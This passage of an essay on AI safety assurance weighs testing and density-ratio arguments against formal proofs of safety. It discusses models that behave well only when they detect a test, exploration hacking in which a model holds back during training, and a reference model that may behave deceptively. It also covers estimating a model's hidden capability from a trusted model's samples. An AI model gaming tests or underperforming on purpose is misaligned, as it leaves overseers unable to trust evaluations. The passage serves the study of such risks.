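One objection is that none of this would work for very capable systems. For these systems, establishing that the reference model is safe is much harder than calculating the density ratio. The ratio takes the same arithmetic for any language model whose probabilities the developer can read. But reviewers may not recognise the harm in a complicated answer, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then.

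Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about testing generally. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, the developer may conclude that it fails less than once per million miles. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles.) But the estimate might stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Tests of AI systems likewise assume that the test inputs resemble those in use, so it is hard to rule out a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

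If a model holds back during training, which is called exploration hacking, a modest gain in reward may come from the model's restraint rather than from any limit on the optimiser. AISI suggests estimating how much a model should discover with more training by drawing many samples from a trusted model and keeping the best. A model that discovers much less than this may be holding back. The estimate is only a lower bound, and it requires a model that developers already trust.

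#### Proof as an alternative

Some researchers would therefore replace testing with proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes having a powerful AI find the proof, since people may never be able to prove anything about a very complex AI themselves. People would need to trust only the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours are complex enough. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The paper recommends requiring a separate proof for each decision. Some safe systems would still lack a proof. Developers could use only the systems that have one, but they would then give up some usefulness, as with other strong assumptions.

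The better reply to the objection is that worst-case claims also depend on premises nobody can fully verify. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes its title from logic, where a Π₁ statement says that something holds in every case. One harmful run refutes such a statement, but no finite number of harmless runs proves it. The paper argues that even when a verifier accepts a proof of safety, the deployed system is guaranteed to be safe only under four conditions, including that the verifier accepts only valid proofs and that the mathematical definition of safety matches what people mean by the word.

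That second condition brings back the original problem, since a formal specification has to capture at least part of what people want. *Provably safe systems* responds that some valuable properties, such as those in cybersecurity, are easy to specify. This doesn't help with a claim that an assistant's advice is good for its users. The STARC bounds have the same weakness, since they require the distance to a true reward that nobody observes.

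So the objection doesn't give developers a reason to prefer worst-case claims in general, but the premises do fail in different ways. A bad definition of safety is wrong from the start, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to exploit it. A pressure limit can be correct when approved and wrong a month later because somebody changed one number in a configuration file. Developers can guard against this by recording every training run, prompt and sample count, and by blocking releases that exceed the limit, but those records won't show whether the reference model was behaving deceptively when it produced its 3 million harmless answers.
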